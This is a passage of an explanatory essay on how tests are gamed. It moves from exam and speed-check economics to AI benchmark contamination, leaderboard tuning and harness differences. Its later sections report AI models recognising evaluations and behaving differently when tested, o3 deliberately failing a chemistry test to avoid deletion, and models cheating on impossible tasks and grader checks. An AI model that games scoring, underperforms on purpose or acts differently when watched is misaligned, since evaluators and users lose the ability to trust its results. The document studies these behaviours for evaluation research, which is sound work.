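Eeckhout and colleagues also criticise Lazear for assuming that everything outside the announced pool is completely safe to ignore. Suppose that half of the 100 exam items take 1 unit of effort to learn and the other half take 8, and the examiner can't tell which are which. There are again ten questions, and the penalty for a miss is equivalent to 50 units of effort. If the examiner draws from all 100 items, pupils learn the 50 easy ones. If he announces a pool of 62, they learn those 62. He does better by giving 57 items a 16 per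 cent chance each and the other 43 a 2 per cent chance each. Pupils then learn all of the 57 and the easy half of the 43, about 78 items. An examiner can do this by telling pupils that some topics are unlikely to come up but not ruled out.

#### Radar controls in Flanders

Police in the Belgian province of East Flanders announced some of their radar speed checks in newspapers, on the radio and online, and ran others unannounced. Each announcement named a 30 to 40 km section of road and a six-hour period, but not the direction, the exact place or how long the radar would operate. The police nearly always hid the radar so that drivers couldn't brake for it and then speed up again.

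Eeckhout and colleagues analysed records from 2000 to 2003. On the two main motorways, a driver's chance of passing an active radar was 20 to 24 per cent during an announced control and below 2 per cent at other times. After allowing for traffic, weekday, season and other conditions, they estimate announcements reduced the share of speeding drivers by 5 to 16 per cent on one motorway and 8 to 10 per cent on the other. On a third, much shorter road, the estimated reduction was 2 to 4 per cent and could easily be due to chance.

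These effects are small, given that the chance of detection rose more than tenfold. On the second motorway, about 5 per cent of drivers were speeding fast enough to get a ticket when no control was announced, compared with about 4.5 per cent when one was. The police also behaved much as the model predicts. When their annual budget for tickets more than doubled between 2000 and 2002, they announced controls five times as often but barely changed the intensity of each one.

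The data show that drivers respond to announcements, but they don't show that announcing controls works better than keeping them all secret. Comparing the two policies would require knowing how many people speed when the chance of a control is between 2 and 20 per cent. The police hardly ever chose an intensity in that range, and the researchers acknowledge that they can't estimate how drivers would respond to it.

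#### Drivers who can take another road

The model also requires that people can't easily leave the group the police have chosen. This is true of groups defined by eye colour, and the researchers argue that it is mostly true of drivers on Flemish motorways, because the alternative is a slow country road. Slowing down by 20 km/h on the motorway adds only about three minutes over 40 km.

Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned police stations in the Indian state of Rajasthan to keep drink-driving checkpoints at the best location or rotate them among three. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17 per cent and night deaths by 25 per cent, while fixed ones had no significant effect. Drivers had learnt about the checkpoints and responded strategically, so fixed checkpoints became predictable even without an announcement.

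### Rewarding only what a test measures

Lazear's examiner could ask about any item and leaves some out only to save money. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), Holmstrom and Milgrom consider work that nobody can measure well. Their main example is a teacher who divides her effort between basic skills, which an exam can test, and curiosity or creative thinking, which they assume an exam can't.

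Without measurement error, their formula for the best bonus per unit of effort on basic skills is

bonus = *B*₁ − *d* × *B*₂

where *B*₁ is the value of a little more effort on basic skills, *B*₂ is the value of a little more effort on the untested part, and *d* is how much untested effort each extra unit of tested effort displaces. If the values are 10 and 15 and an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour of the rest, the best bonus is 2.5. If it displaces 0.8 hours, the formula gives −2, and the school shouldn't pay a bonus at all. Measurement error lowers a positive bonus further if the teacher dislikes risk. But if teaching basic skills makes the untested part easier to teach, *d* is negative and the school should pay more than 10.

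Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove that a fixed wage can be better than any bonus, even when the bonus is based on a perfectly accurate measurement. Their example is a building contractor whose punctuality is easy to measure and whose care is not, though the job is worthless without care. Any bonus for punctuality makes him put all his effort into speed. On a fixed wage, he is willing to do a certain amount of work and doesn't mind how he divides it, so he follows the customer's instructions. They assume that he is willing to work without a bonus and can move effort freely between the two tasks.

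Lazear doesn't think this problem matters much for basic schooling. He argues that critics usually complain about material that an exam could include but doesn't. He cites Koretz's example of a test that always asks about regular polygons and never about irregular ones, which would be just as easy to test. He is right about polygons, and less predictable questions would help there. But keeping the questions secret won't stop schools from neglecting curiosity if no version of the exam measures it.

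Schools and firms can reduce the problem by giving the measured and unmeasured tasks to different people and paying by results only those who do the measured tasks. They can also hide how much each task will count. *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision* (Ederer, Holden and Meyer, 2018) finds that this discourages people from concentrating on whichever task is easiest for them, but exposes them to more risk.

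### Which result bears on which decision

| Decision | Relevant result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| How much of a test to publish | Lazear: publish enough to make preparation worthwhile, and keep the rest open | The European road test has published limits on altitude and temperature but no set sequence of speeds |
| Where to concentrate inspections | Eeckhout and colleagues: check one group heavily and the rest lightly, if light checks deter too little and people can't switch groups | Announced radar controls in Flanders |
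| How much should depend on the score | Holmstrom and Milgrom: less, if the score draws effort away from valuable work that nobody can measure | Teachers' pay based on state exams |
| How to disguise a test | None of these models answers this | Engine software that recognises rollers |

Lazear notes that announcing a test and keeping it secret give the same incentives when the test covers every item. Fuel meters and continuous air monitors come close to full coverage of the quantities they record, so a regulator gains little by hiding when they operate.

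## Published AI benchmarks: scores tuned by developers

AI developers train their models on text from much of the web, which includes many published tests. A model can therefore learn test items without anyone deciding that it should, whereas the pupil in Lazear's analysis decides which items are worth learning.

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A program called a harness gives the model each task, carries out the model's actions, such as running code, and passes the result to a grader. The grader may compare the answer with a stored one or run hidden tests on the model's code. The score is usually the percentage of tasks solved. Developers quote these scores when they release a model, and readers use them to judge how well it will do on other work.

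A score can rise in four ways without a matching rise in ability:

| Way | What happens | Closest case among cars and schools |
|---|---|---|
| Contamination | The training data contain test items or their answers | Pupils who have seen the exam paper |
| Training on similar tasks | The developer trains the model on tasks written to resemble the benchmark | A year of practice on old exam papers |
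| Picking the best variant | The developer tests many versions and reports the highest score | Reporting only the most favourable coast-down runs |
| Submitting another model | The tested model differs from the one people can use | A specially prepared test car |

*Measuring what Matters* (2025) states that contamination is likely even when developers act in good faith. It also notes that a whole field can overfit a popular benchmark, because researchers keep the methods that raise its score and drop the others.

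### Test questions in the training data

*Infini-gram mini* (2025) searched huge public collections of web text for benchmark questions. It classed 27.7 per cent of the questions in MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice exam, as contaminated in one collection that ends in 2022. It also classed 16.2 per cent of the questions in the harder MMLU-Pro as contaminated in that collection. MMLU-Pro came out in 2024, but its writers had reused older questions.

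Having a test question in its training data doesn't necessarily raise a model's score much. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) controlled how much of a mathematics test small models saw during training. Further training on fresh text reduced the effect, and later training on practice problems could lower the test score by overwriting memorised answers. The largest model had 344 million parameters, far fewer than commercial models have, so the size of these effects may not carry over.

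*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) looked for leaks in four public base models, which have so far been trained mainly to continue text. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and a test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some models then wrote out other questions from the same test. The researchers counted an item as leaked only if the model reproduced the whole question and the reference answer, and neither had appeared in its input. They then recalculated each model's average score over 20 benchmarks with every leaked item marked wrong.

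| Base model | Leaked items in HumanEval, a programming test | Average score | Average with leaked items marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash (Baidu) | 96.3% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 (Xiaomi) | 73.8% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview (Tencent) | 6.7% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last. It had reproduced HumanEval problems in their original order and repeated a typing error from one reference solution. This is very direct evidence of contamination, though it doesn't show whether anyone at Baidu put the test into the training data on purpose.

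The corrected averages are probably too low, because a model might have solved some leaked items without having seen them. ERNIE's HumanEval score falls from 100 to under 4 per cent, which can't be a fair estimate of its programming ability. On the other hand, the method misses any item that a model has memorised but doesn't write out.

Hidden tests can leak as well. Schaeffer and Räuker reported in 2026 that Kimi K3.1, a Chinese model, mentioned rules found only in the hidden tests of the benchmark Terminal-Bench in 23 per cent of its attempts, while its predecessor never did. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the check with a related model, Kimi K3.1 Pro. An automatic judge found such rules in 9 of 63 tasks, compared with 1 of 63 for the older Kimi K3.

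In a task asking for a Bach-style chorale, K3.1 Pro listed the four vocal ranges that the hidden test checked. The model could have learned these from harmony textbooks, which give typical ranges for each voice. It is harder to explain why K3.1 kept applying a hidden rule after Schaeffer and Räuker edited the task to contradict it.

### Faulty tests and leaked answers in SWE-bench

A benchmark can also mislead because its own tests are wrong, which is nobody's gaming. Two coding benchmarks had both problems.

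SWE-bench tests whether a model can fix a real fault in an open-source program. The model receives a description of the fault and the code from before the repair, and it passes if its change satisfies hidden tests. In 2024 OpenAI had software engineers review 1,699 of these problems and kept 500 that seemed sound. Scores on this set, SWE-bench Verified, became standard in announcements of new models. On 23 February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting these scores and, in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), urged other developers to do the same.

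OpenAI had re-examined 138 problems that one of its models, o3, could not solve consistently in 64 attempts. It found serious faults in 82 of the 138 (59.4 per cent), or about 16 per cent of the whole benchmark. Some tests rejected correct solutions because they required a function name that the problem description never mentioned, and others because they checked for features that the description had left out. A model that solved every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84 per cent, when the best score at the time was 80.9 per cent.

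Unlike these faults, contamination raises scores. OpenAI first suspected it when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that should have been almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter, "edit_only", that the description didn't explicitly ask for. In its written reasoning, the model recalled the parameter from the program's release notes.

OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. Each could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording for some tasks, and Gemini did so for one task given only its identification number. OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model had memorized, so the audit can't show how many points contamination added. But it suggests that the last few points on SWE-bench Verified depended heavily on memorization, because a model that has memorized the original repair has the best chance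 of passing a test that rejects other correct repairs.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests OpenAI may have a strategic motive, since a contaminated benchmark can inflate its rivals' scores. But OpenAI's evidence also pointed to contamination in its own model. No developer had to cheat to cause the contamination, because the programs and their repairs are public and many developers train on public code.

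OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found fewer and milder leaks. It later retracted that recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. Scores on the benchmark's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. AI agents supervised by humans classed 200 tasks as broken, and software engineers classed 249 as broken in a second review. OpenAI estimates that about 30 per cent of the tasks are broken.

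This audit criticised the tasks and did not accuse any developer of gaming them. The best model must have passed quite a few of the broken tasks, because no model could have scored much above 70 per cent if all of them had been impossible. The two reviews found tests that accepted incomplete repairs in only 4 and 9 per cent of the tasks. Lucky guesses or memory may account for the remaining passes. By November 2026 researchers had moved on to a second version, and *What RL on Expert-Built Tasks Teaches Nemotron 3.5 Super* (2026) reports results for 635 of its tasks.

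### New tasks of the same kind

Researchers can measure the effect of contamination by writing new tasks that match the old ones in type and difficulty, then comparing models' scores on the two sets. In 2024 Hugh Zhang and colleagues wrote GSM1k, a set of new arithmetic word problems modelled on the popular benchmark GSM8K. Several families of models did worse on the new problems, but the strongest models of the time did about equally well on both sets. School arithmetic is now too easy to tell leading models apart, so GSM1k is useful mainly as an example of the method.

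Testing a model on new questions of the same type works like the parallel form that researchers gave to third-graders in 1990, and it has the same limitation. It will detect a model that has memorised the old questions, but not one that has practised on thousands of similar questions, because that practice helps equally with the old and new ones. Detecting the effect of practice requires new tasks that differ from the old ones in a way that shouldn't affect a capable model's score.

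MaxxBench, which Lo and Lo published in 2026, takes this approach. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from the coding benchmark DeepSWE and adjusts the tests to match. A change can be as small as requiring file names in lower case. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* repeated the comparison, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8 per cent of the original tasks and 62.5 per cent of the modified ones. Kimi K3.1 Pro's score fell from 83.8 to 68.0 per cent.

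Drops of 13 and 16 points suggest tuning only if the modified tasks are no harder than the originals, and an added requirement can easily make a task harder. A model trained before DeepSWE was published would provide the missing comparison. If that model also lost 10 points on the modified tasks, tuning could explain only the remaining 3 to 6 points. The excess gap for air monitors was calculated by the same kind of subtraction.

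### Who could see FrontierMath

A benchmark's makers can also withhold part of it from developers. FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI. Nearly all of it is private, but OpenAI paid for it. Epoch explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems, owned them, and had the solutions to all but a planned set of 50. Epoch admitted that many of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the arrangement. Its contract barred it from disclosing the funding without OpenAI's permission, which it received only shortly before OpenAI announced its o3 model.

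In a comment on the LessWrong forum post *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, Epoch said it had a verbal agreement that OpenAI would not train models on the benchmark's problems. Even if OpenAI kept to the agreement, it could have used the problems to choose between versions of a model, which would also tune the result.

The held-out set was meant to let Epoch test OpenAI's models, and everyone else's, on problems whose solutions no developer had. Epoch later added a harder group of problems, Tier 4, to the original Tiers 1–3. By the time of Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, access to the private problems was as follows:

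| Part | Private problems | Problems OpenAI could see | Solutions OpenAI had |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 290 | 290 | 237 |
| Tier 4 | 48 | 28 | 28 |

On FrontierMath Tier 4, OpenAI's models did worse on the problems whose solutions the company had. They should have done better on these if its access had inflated their scores. GPT-5.2 Pro solved 5 of the 28 problems that OpenAI could see and 10 of the 20 that it couldn't. Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4* described this as "no evidence of over-fitting". GPT-5.4 Pro solved 25 per cent of the first group and 55 per cent of the second. On Tiers 1–3, it solved 52 per cent of the problems whose solutions OpenAI had and 42 per cent of the others. Epoch found neither of GPT-5.4 Pro's differences statistically significant.

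These results make large-scale memorisation unlikely, but they don't rule out a smaller advantage. The held-out Tier 4 problems may be easier than the others, which would hide some inflation. On Tiers 1–3, the held-out group has only 53 problems, so a true difference of 10 points could easily be mistaken for chance.

FrontierMath also had faults unrelated to access. In June 2026 Epoch AI corrected 135 problems and removed 12, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. Together these made up 42 per cent of the benchmark.

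### Llama 4 and the private variants on LMArena

LMArena, also known as Chatbot Arena, has no stored answers to leak. A visitor types a request, sees answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings *R*, which relate to the chance that model A beats model B roughly as follows:

chance = 1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ᴮ − *R*ᴬ)/400))

A model with a lead of 100 points should win about 64 per cent of its contests.

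In April 2025 Meta entered a model called Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental in LMArena's ranking, where it briefly placed second. The Llama 4 Maverick that Meta released to the public was a different model. In a statement quoted by Willison (2025), LMArena wrote that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customised the experimental model to appeal to human voters. The site published more than 2,000 of the contests, added the public version to its ranking and tightened its rules. The rules, as updated in April 2026, require developers to confirm in writing that the model they test before release is the one they will release. If the two differ, Arena, as the site is now called, removes the model from the ranking until it can retest it.

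Ferrara (2026) compares the episode with Volkswagen's software in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, a preprint that has not been peer reviewed. The comparison is loose, because the experimental model didn't need to recognise a test. People at Meta chose which model to send, much as a carmaker might send the laboratory a specially prepared car, and they did include "experimental" in its name.

#### Choosing the best of many

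Developers could also test unnamed variants of a model on the site before a release and publish only the best. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025), in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, traced 27 such variants to Meta in the weeks before Llama 4, and 43 when they included the site's ranking for image tasks. They found 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories.

Some of the benefit is luck. Suppose a developer enters 50 equally good variants and each gets 3,000 votes. The random error in each rating is then about 6 points, and the luckiest variant will on average score about 13 points too high. LMArena gives a similar figure of 11 points in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* and adds that the advantage fades as new votes come in after the release. A lead of 11 points means winning less than 52 per cent of contests.

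Singh and colleagues had suggested much larger gains in their paper, about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Both figures come from a simulation. LMArena objected, fairly, that the result depends on how widely the simulated variants differ, and that the researchers had chosen that spread arbitrarily.

In a real trial, Singh and colleagues entered the same model twice under different names and got ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models in between. LMArena replied, correctly, that the difference was within the margin of error, but a developer that can withdraw the lower rating benefits from such error. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, a difference that is harder to attribute to chance.

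When voters really do prefer one variant to the others, it will keep its advantage in fresh votes. LMArena considers selecting a winner this way useful, since a good benchmark should help developers find their best model. Whether it counts as gaming depends on what people take the ranking to measure. A model that voters like in a short contest may be no better at long or difficult work, where users can't judge the answer at a glance.

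#### Practising on the voters' requests

Each variant also gives its developer more of the visitors' requests, which it can use for training. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all the data on the site, while 83 models with publicly available weights had together received less than a third. When they trained a model on different mixtures of data, raising the share from the site from zero to 70 per cent increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. The model improved little on other tasks, as one would expect from tuning.

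LMArena pointed out that ArenaHard uses only 500 fixed requests and an AI judge instead of human voters, so the experiment doesn't show that ratings on the site would rise as much. It also rejected the charge of favouritism. Its policy had been public since March 2024, and any developer could enter as many variants as the site had room for. It had tested nine unreleased models for Cohere, a competitor of Meta and Google that employs several of the study's authors. Still, LMArena promised to state explicitly that developers may test several variants. It also said that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's rating as provisional until that model had 2,000 new votes.

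### One model, two scores

In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules and goals the player must work out. The model scored 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the standard harness is the same for every developer's models. In that harness, the model can carry forward only the notes it chooses to write down between moves. The second harness uses memory features that OpenAI built for its models. It keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses the record when it gets too long.

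OpenAI had pointed out the difference in July, in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded the private reasoning of OpenAI's earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record became too long. Keeping the reasoning and condensing the record raised the model's score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3 per cent.

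Memory affected Astra's score more than the amount of reasoning did. With OpenAI's memory features, Astra scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting, well above its best result without them.

The higher score isn't the result of cheating. ARC Prize ran both tests, published both results and described both harnesses, and OpenAI uses the same memory features in its own products. The standard harness compares models under equal conditions, while the other shows how well Astra can perform for customers with the features designed for it. It would be tuning if OpenAI had built memory features that worked only for these games and weren't available to customers.

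Comparing scores across harnesses misleads readers. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent, which came from the standard harness. The Next Web admits in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own coverage had made this comparison. Astra's like-for-like score is 62.7 per cent.

### Gains that held up on fresh tasks

Even that smaller figure is a large improvement. On ARC Prize's unpublished games, with the standard harness, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 0.4 per cent, GPT-5.6 Sol 7.8 and Astra 62.7. Tuning may have contributed, since developers can practise on the public games, but the drops of 13 and 16 points on MaxxBench are much smaller than Astra's 55-point gain over GPT-5.6 Sol.

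Other tests that developers could not have memorised support the same conclusion. In MaxxBench, both models kept most of their score on the modified tasks, solving more than three-fifths of them. Half of GPT-5.2 Pro's answers to FrontierMath's held-out Tier 4 problems were right, when the previous record for the whole tier was 19 per cent. After the model solved a problem by the mathematician Joel Hass, he proposed a harder version, which it also solved.

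Unsolved problems offer the strongest protection against leaked answers. *FrontierMath Erdős*, by Adamczewski and Bloom, contains 68 mathematical conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and requires a computer-checkable proof or disproof of each. With a budget of $300 per problem, Astra solved two of the 68 (3 per cent).

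## AI models that recognise or exploit the test themselves

An AI model can learn to tell a test from ordinary use, or to score points by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, without anyone designing it to do either. By contrast, Volkswagen's engineers put the official test cycles into the engine software, and people at Meta chose which model to enter on LMArena.

Models first learn to continue text, and some of that text is about AI tests. Developers then use reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a grader scores the attempts and training strengthens whatever led to high scores. A model can score highly by working out what the grader rewards. According to OpenAI, o3 and newer models reasoned more about how a task was graded or supervised as this training went on, even when the task was a game.

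Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, found signs of the distinction even earlier in training. They studied the Olmo models, which have copies available from several stages of training. In the copies that had only learnt to continue text, internal activity already differed between test questions and ordinary requests.

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell that it is being tested. This ability distorts a test result only if the model behaves differently when it recognises the test, and it makes the model look safer only if the model then behaves more safely. The evidence that models recognise tests is much stronger than the evidence for either change in behaviour.

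### How well models recognise a test

In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, for example whether the conversation was meant to accomplish a practical task or to measure performance. A transcript's score is the share of answers that indicate a test.

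Li and colleagues report the results as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen test transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5. The models ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Li and colleagues say that a 2025 study by Needham and colleagues found values of up to 0.83 across nine models, and up to 0.95 on transcripts in which the model worked as an agent with tools. The two studies used different transcripts and questions, so the rise from 0.83 to 0.89 doesn't measure progress.

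Even a model that scores 0.89 makes many mistakes, but, as with Volkswagen's software, mistaking ordinary use for a test would not stop it from passing tests. A model that became more careful whenever a request looked slightly like a test would behave well in most tests, though it would sometimes be unnecessarily cautious with real users.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit, because a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to notice one unprompted. This assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has checked. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that asking a model doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while it was answering the original request.

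The choice of real transcripts also affects the result. Every judging model rated conversations with Claude Opus 4.5 the least test-like, and which model took part in a real conversation explained 11 per cent of the variation in scores. The scores therefore partly reflect the style of the model in the transcript.

### What models write about being tested

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers count how often this reasoning mentions a possible test. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gives figures from a study by OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for deceptive behaviour. In an experimental reinforcement-learning run, the rate rose from 2 per cent in an early version of the model to 20.6 per cent in a late one. In a separate, much smaller run meant to make a model less deceptive, the rate rose even though the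 researchers had removed every training example that mentioned being tested.

Apollo found its highest rate up to then in Muse Spark, which Meta released in April 2026. Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes the company's own check of its alignment tests, which examine whether a model behaves as intended. The model's reasoning showed that it at least suspected a test in 10.9 per cent of samples and clearly recognised one in 3.9 per cent. Suspicion averaged 17.6 per cent on published tests and 1.0 per cent on internal tests that nobody had discussed publicly.

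That difference would make sense if Muse Spark had learnt about the published tests from its training data. Meta also suggests that its internal tests may have looked more realistic. The subject of a test matters too, since a scenario that tells a model to lie is suspicious in itself. Two versions of one such test, DeceptionBench, each raised suspicion in about 36 per cent of samples, compared with an average of 9 per cent for the other four published tests. Realism seems to reduce suspicion. When UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, simulated a coding agent at work inside an AI company, models considered whether they were being tested much less often than in the standard version of the same software.

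A model can recognise a test without mentioning it, so a low rate of such remarks isn't necessarily good news. O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* cites the institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.6, which correctly identified 80 per cent of evaluations, compared with 72 per cent for its predecessor. But it mentioned being tested in only 2.3 per cent of interactions, down from 11 per cent. According to the news site Forkast, Apollo's figure for GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 per cent, down from 43 per cent for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have recognised fewer tests or only mentioned them less often.

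Heidari and colleagues compared the written answers of six open models with their internal activity. They used 16 pairs of prompts that announced either a real user or an AI evaluator to identify the activity associated with each. This signal separated test questions from ordinary requests in all six models, with an AUROC above 0.7 in the best layer. Yet at least 93.9 per cent of each model's answers to test questions showed no sign that the model recognised a test, and the strength of the internal signal hardly predicted which answers did. The test questions also differed from the ordinary requests in subject and style, so the signal may partly reflect those differences.

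Heidari and colleagues describe an outside evaluator that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model mentioned being tested so often. That was prudent, but frequent mentions of testing don't show that the results are wrong.

### Whether behaviour changes

Meta compared samples in which Muse Spark voiced suspicion with other samples from the same test. It found a statistically significant difference in three tests. Its report gives the number of tests as 20 in one place and 10 in another, and lists results for nine. These are five of them:

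| Test | What the figure measures | With suspicion | Without |
|---|---|---|---|
| AbstentionBench | Declining to answer when it should | 82% | 57% |
| CharXiv Missing Images | Making up the content of a missing image | 14% | 32% |
| IHEval | Following the right instruction when several conflict | 87% | 82% |
| DeceptionBench | Deceiving | 1% | 2% |
| ImpossibleBench | Cheating on tasks with no honest solution | 0% | 0% |

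The first three differences are significant, but suspicion may not have caused them. In one CharXiv sample, the model's output raised the possibility that the test required it to invent an image. The model must already have detected that the image was missing, which it also had to do to answer correctly. AbstentionBench has the same problem, because a model that detects a trick question is more likely both to suspect a test and to decline to answer.

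Even if suspicion of being tested caused the whole difference on AbstentionBench, it would have raised the overall result by only about 2 percentage points, because such suspicion appeared in the model's output in 8.5 per cent of samples. The effect could be larger if the model also recognised tests without stating this in its output.

Experiments provide better evidence of cause and effect. In the study by OpenAI and Apollo, covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed passages that mentioned a test from the model's reasoning, and decreased when they inserted such passages into other reasoning. Hobbhahn calls the change statistically clear, though far from total. He suggests that the model may also have had other aims, or that deleting the visible remarks left some hidden awareness of the test in place.

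Researchers can also suppress the internal activity associated with a model's awareness of being tested. When Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model mentioned tests less and misbehaved more, according to Hobbhahn. The effects on Opus 4.6 were smaller. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes Anthropic's finding of "modest increases" in some misbehaviour, mainly cooperation with harmful instructions and misuse. Anthropic noted that the model may recognise misuse partly by asking whether a request is a test, and would then do the same with real users. Suppression can also impair a model more generally. When Heidari and colleagues made strong changes to internal activity in similar experiments, one model sometimes returned empty answers. Researchers therefore need to check whether equally strong changes unrelated to awareness also increase misbehaviour.

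Other studies have found little effect. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) cites two of them. Knecht and colleagues concluded in 2026 that stated awareness has only a limited influence on behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues compared how often 25 models complied with requests depending on whether they believed they were being observed, and found a difference of more than 1 per cent in only five. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites research by Nayan and colleagues in which recognising a test and acting on that recognition varied independently, so a model that is good at spotting tests won't necessarily behave differently in them.

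### Whether the change makes a model look safer

All three significant differences in Muse Spark's results were improvements. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites other studies in which stated awareness of being evaluated was correlated with more refusals and inflated safety scores.

Test awareness can also have the opposite effect, making a model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Abdelnabi and Salem (2025), in *The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models*, describe a model that refused a harmful request but complied after they strengthened its internal signs of test awareness. In other examples, a model carried out harmful tasks after reasoning that the situation was hypothetical. A safety test would make such models look more dangerous than they are in ordinary use.

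A model looks safer when it does worse on ability tests. O'Brien describes an experiment in which OpenAI and Apollo gave o3 a chemistry test with a hidden note saying that models with high scores would be deleted. The model worked out the right answers but submitted enough wrong ones to fail. This shows that a model can underperform on purpose without being told to, although the researchers had supplied the motive. When Meta tested Muse Spark for dangerous abilities, the model almost never stated that it was being tested, and Meta found too little evidence to conclude that it was holding back. Meta acknowledged that these tests could not rule out a model sophisticated enough to underperform while making its results look credible.

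### Exploiting the scoring

A model can cheat on a test without distinguishing it from ordinary use. If training has rewarded it for passing automatic checks by any available means, it may also cheat on a customer's checks. The nearest equivalent in schools is altering the answer sheet.

NIST, the US standards institute, published an account of AI models cheating on evaluations in late 2025. It counts a solution as cheating if it violates what the evaluator intended, whether or not the model broke an explicit rule or should have known better. NIST uses this broad definition because it is concerned with what the score means rather than whether the model is at fault. An unintended solution is weak evidence of how a model will do on real work, and it puts models that solve the task as intended at a disadvantage.

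NIST describes a way to measure cheating in which researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic rewrote benchmark tasks to make them impossible to solve honestly, so any pass indicated cheating. Some leading models cheated in a majority of cases, and more capable models generally cheated more. In Meta's 2026 comparison on ImpossibleBench, a test of this kind, Muse Spark and GPT-5.4 never cheated, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cheated in 11.8 per cent of cases. Muse Spark's output mentioned a suspected test in 12 of its 100 samples, one of which referred to a "classic 'integrity test'". Stated suspicion can't explain its result, because it didn't cheat in the other 88 samples either.

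The effect on a score can be tiny. Anthropic found three more unintended solutions in Opus 4.6's results on BrowseComp, a test of finding information on the web, and lowered the score from 83.97 to 83.73 per cent. In other tests, the result depends on how evaluators treat cheating. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. The time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any other public model it had evaluated with the same harness.

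| Treatment of cheating attempts | Time horizon | 95 per cent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, fails three and cheats on four. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure and 70 per cent if it counts as success, so the tasks lie either beyond its time horizon or well within it. Leaving out the four attempts gives 50 per cent, but this assumes the model would have done as well on those four tasks as on the rest, and models may cheat mostly on tasks they find hard. In METR's case, leaving out cheating attempts also left several of the most informative long tasks with no data.

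METR considers none of the three values robust. Counting cheating as failure is reasonable for a customer who wants to know what the model will achieve within the rules. But it may understate what the model could do if it had to solve every task honestly, which matters more to someone worried about dangerous abilities. METR relied on other evidence to assess those abilities, including OpenAI's benchmark results and the trend in AI capabilities, and concluded that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says the review did not change its conclusions.

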